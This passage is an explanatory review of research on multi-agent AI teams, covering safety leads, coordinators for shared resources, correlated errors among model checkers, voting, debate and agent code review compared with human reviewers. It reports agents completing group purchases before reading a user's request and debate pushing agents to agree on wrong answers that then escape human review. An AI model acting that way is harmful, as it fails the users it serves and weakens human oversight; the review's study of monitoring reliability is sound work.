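The group chat's effect on the sepsis task varied widely by model. It raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points and Opus 4.7's by 16, but did not help Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. More communication seems to help only if some agent uses it to take charge of the problem.

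Review by other agents was no more reliable. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and reviews by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None closed the gap consistently. The researchers left reviews out of their analysis of causes, so we don't know why. One possibility is that a reviewer who must approve or reject one coder's part still isn't responsible for the finished program.

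The safety lead was a coder with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, having one restored most of the testing and fixing that single agents did. The specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, barely changed how often agents tested anything, but it seems to have made each coder more cautious. Using both was the most reliable option, although on the news task it closed only about two thirds of the gap.

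In a third set of tests, teams wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom made unethical requests, such as for help evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score, which a language model assigned, above a single agent's. With several newer models, there was little or no gap between team and single-agent scores to close. All the teams in the study ran on Claude models, so other developers' models might respond differently.

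### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

The agents in those teams had a common goal. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent served a different user, and the users had to share something scarce. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients a full clinic calendar, and friends or travellers a group order or booking. *Worse Together* compared teams of agents that could message each other with a single coordinator that served everyone. These are the results for two Claude models, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome.

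| Shared resource | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Team, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 | Team, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

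The reasons differed between settings. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of 16. In the clinic, teams often failed patients even though an agent had the necessary information. When an Opus 5 team failed an urgent patient whose facts had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80 per cent of cases. Opus 5 teams did better in the clinic when they could use only the calendar and shared notes than when they could also send direct messages. In the group orders, agents often completed the purchase before reading the message with the request.

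The remedies had to match these causes. Adding a team lead helped a great deal with the computing budget, where nobody was setting priorities. For group orders, letting only a lead complete the purchase did no better than running the failed cases again. Blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed cases, compared with 45.5 per cent for a rerun. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's team to 95.3 per cent, well above the result with a coordinator.

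Paliskara and colleagues let the coordinator see every user's request, an advantage it wouldn't always have. Rival companies are unlikely to share one agent, and there may be nobody with the authority to appoint a lead. A rule built into the shared platform, like the one about unread messages, is often more practical.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose an agent does take responsibility for checking, but runs on a similar model. How much it adds depends on how often both agents miss the same errors, as it does when a person checks an agent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

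p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors, the chance that both miss the same error is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family. At that correlation, 4.2 per cent of errors get past both checkers. This is less than the 10 per cent that get past one checker, but about four times the 1 per cent that would get past two independent checkers.

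*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. In one set of multiple-choice results from 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. In another set, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had made them. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, since good models that give the same correct answer will all be marked wrong if the key is wrong.

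Later studies found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated that if the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the panel is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. For nine models from seven families, r was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. The models were judging how to interpret short texts, which people often disagree about too, so panels may do better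 on clearer questions.

### Whether mixing model families helps

The evidence is mixed on whether using models from different developers helps avoid a monoculture. Gorbett and colleagues found that it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example above, that would reduce the errors that get past both checkers from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. Keeping the same model family but lowering each checker's miss rate from 10 to 7 per cent would reduce them to 2.8 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues also found that mixing families made little difference to how often two models accepted the same false claim, and with one method of measurement, it made this slightly more common.

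Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, were more positive. They tested 37 models and found that checking helped most when the checker came from a different family, and least when a model checked its own answers. Their models judged other models' solutions, whereas those in Gorbett and colleagues' study judged fixed claims that the models hadn't written. This difference matters because models tend to accept reasoning that resembles their own. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used medical images, every model was also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced it, even without being told whose answer it was. A checker from a different family therefore seems most useful when one agent reviews another's work.

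Giving each agent a different number in its prompt is a much simpler change that can sometimes keep agents on the same model from clashing. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs, but too many agents requested the same resource. Different numbers raised the average for Gemini groups from 5.0 jobs to 7.25, while giving all nine agents the same number raised it only to 5.5. Numbering made no difference with Claude Haiku, whose agents all chose the same resource whatever number they had.

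### Votes and debates

Voting works when the agents' errors are independent enough. If three agents are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right 78 per cent of the time.

Debate between agents improves their answers less than one might expect. *Debate or Vote* (2025) explains why with a mathematical model in which agents update their beliefs after seeing each other's answers. Suppose three of five agents are right and each then copies a random teammate. On average, as many agents will switch to the right answer as away from it, so three will still be right. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the vote at the end.

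In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point over a first vote for two of three models and had no clear effect for the third. It also made the agents more likely to all agree on a wrong answer. If a company has a person review only the cases where agents disagree, debate can keep those wrong answers from being reviewed.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that debate improves answers on average if agents express more confidence when they are right and the others give weight to that confidence. Starting with more varied answers also helps, because the right one is then more likely to be among them. *When Debate Helps* (2026) similarly found that debate's gains were larger when the first proposals included a correct answer.

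### Something outside the agents to test against

A right answer helps a team of agents only if the team can tell that it is right. In the study of Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a vote couldn't identify which one. But with security flaws, someone can examine a reported flaw and see whether it is real. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), Grok 4.6 alone found 78.1 per cent of 265 known flaws, and the agents tested found 91.3 per cent between them. A company can act on a single agent's report without waiting for a majority, if it has time to investigate the false alarms.

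Lu and colleagues likewise found that checking helped most with mathematics and logic, where a checker can work through each step. Reid and colleagues consider software unusually suitable for agents because programs can test the results and errors appear quickly. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), even a copy of the same model can be useful as a checker if it brings in new evidence. For example, a second agent that recalculates a total from the original invoices can catch a mistake that an agent reading only the summary would miss.

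However, access to tests doesn't guarantee a good check. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 code changes that had passed a standard set of tests. Stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could write and run their own tests, but even at the best setting they accepted 45 per cent of the wrong changes. For 32 of the 55, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests looked for, so the reviewers may have done better than this figure suggests. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), by contrast, a coding agent accepted none of 157 faulty programs but rejected 18 per cent of the correct ones.

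*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of agents with people. It uses 1,000 bugs from public software projects. Human reviewers caught half of them before the code was accepted and missed the other half, which people found later. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, found 71.9 per cent of all the bugs, including most of those the reviewers missed. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7 per cent.

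Replacing the human reviewers with the agent would have let through 28 per cent of these bugs, compared with 17.9 per cent if both had checked. People were better at finding code that would be hard to maintain, and agents were better at finding severe bugs. Agents did up to 25.5 per cent worse on a large company's private code, where finding bugs more often depended on knowledge of the wider project.
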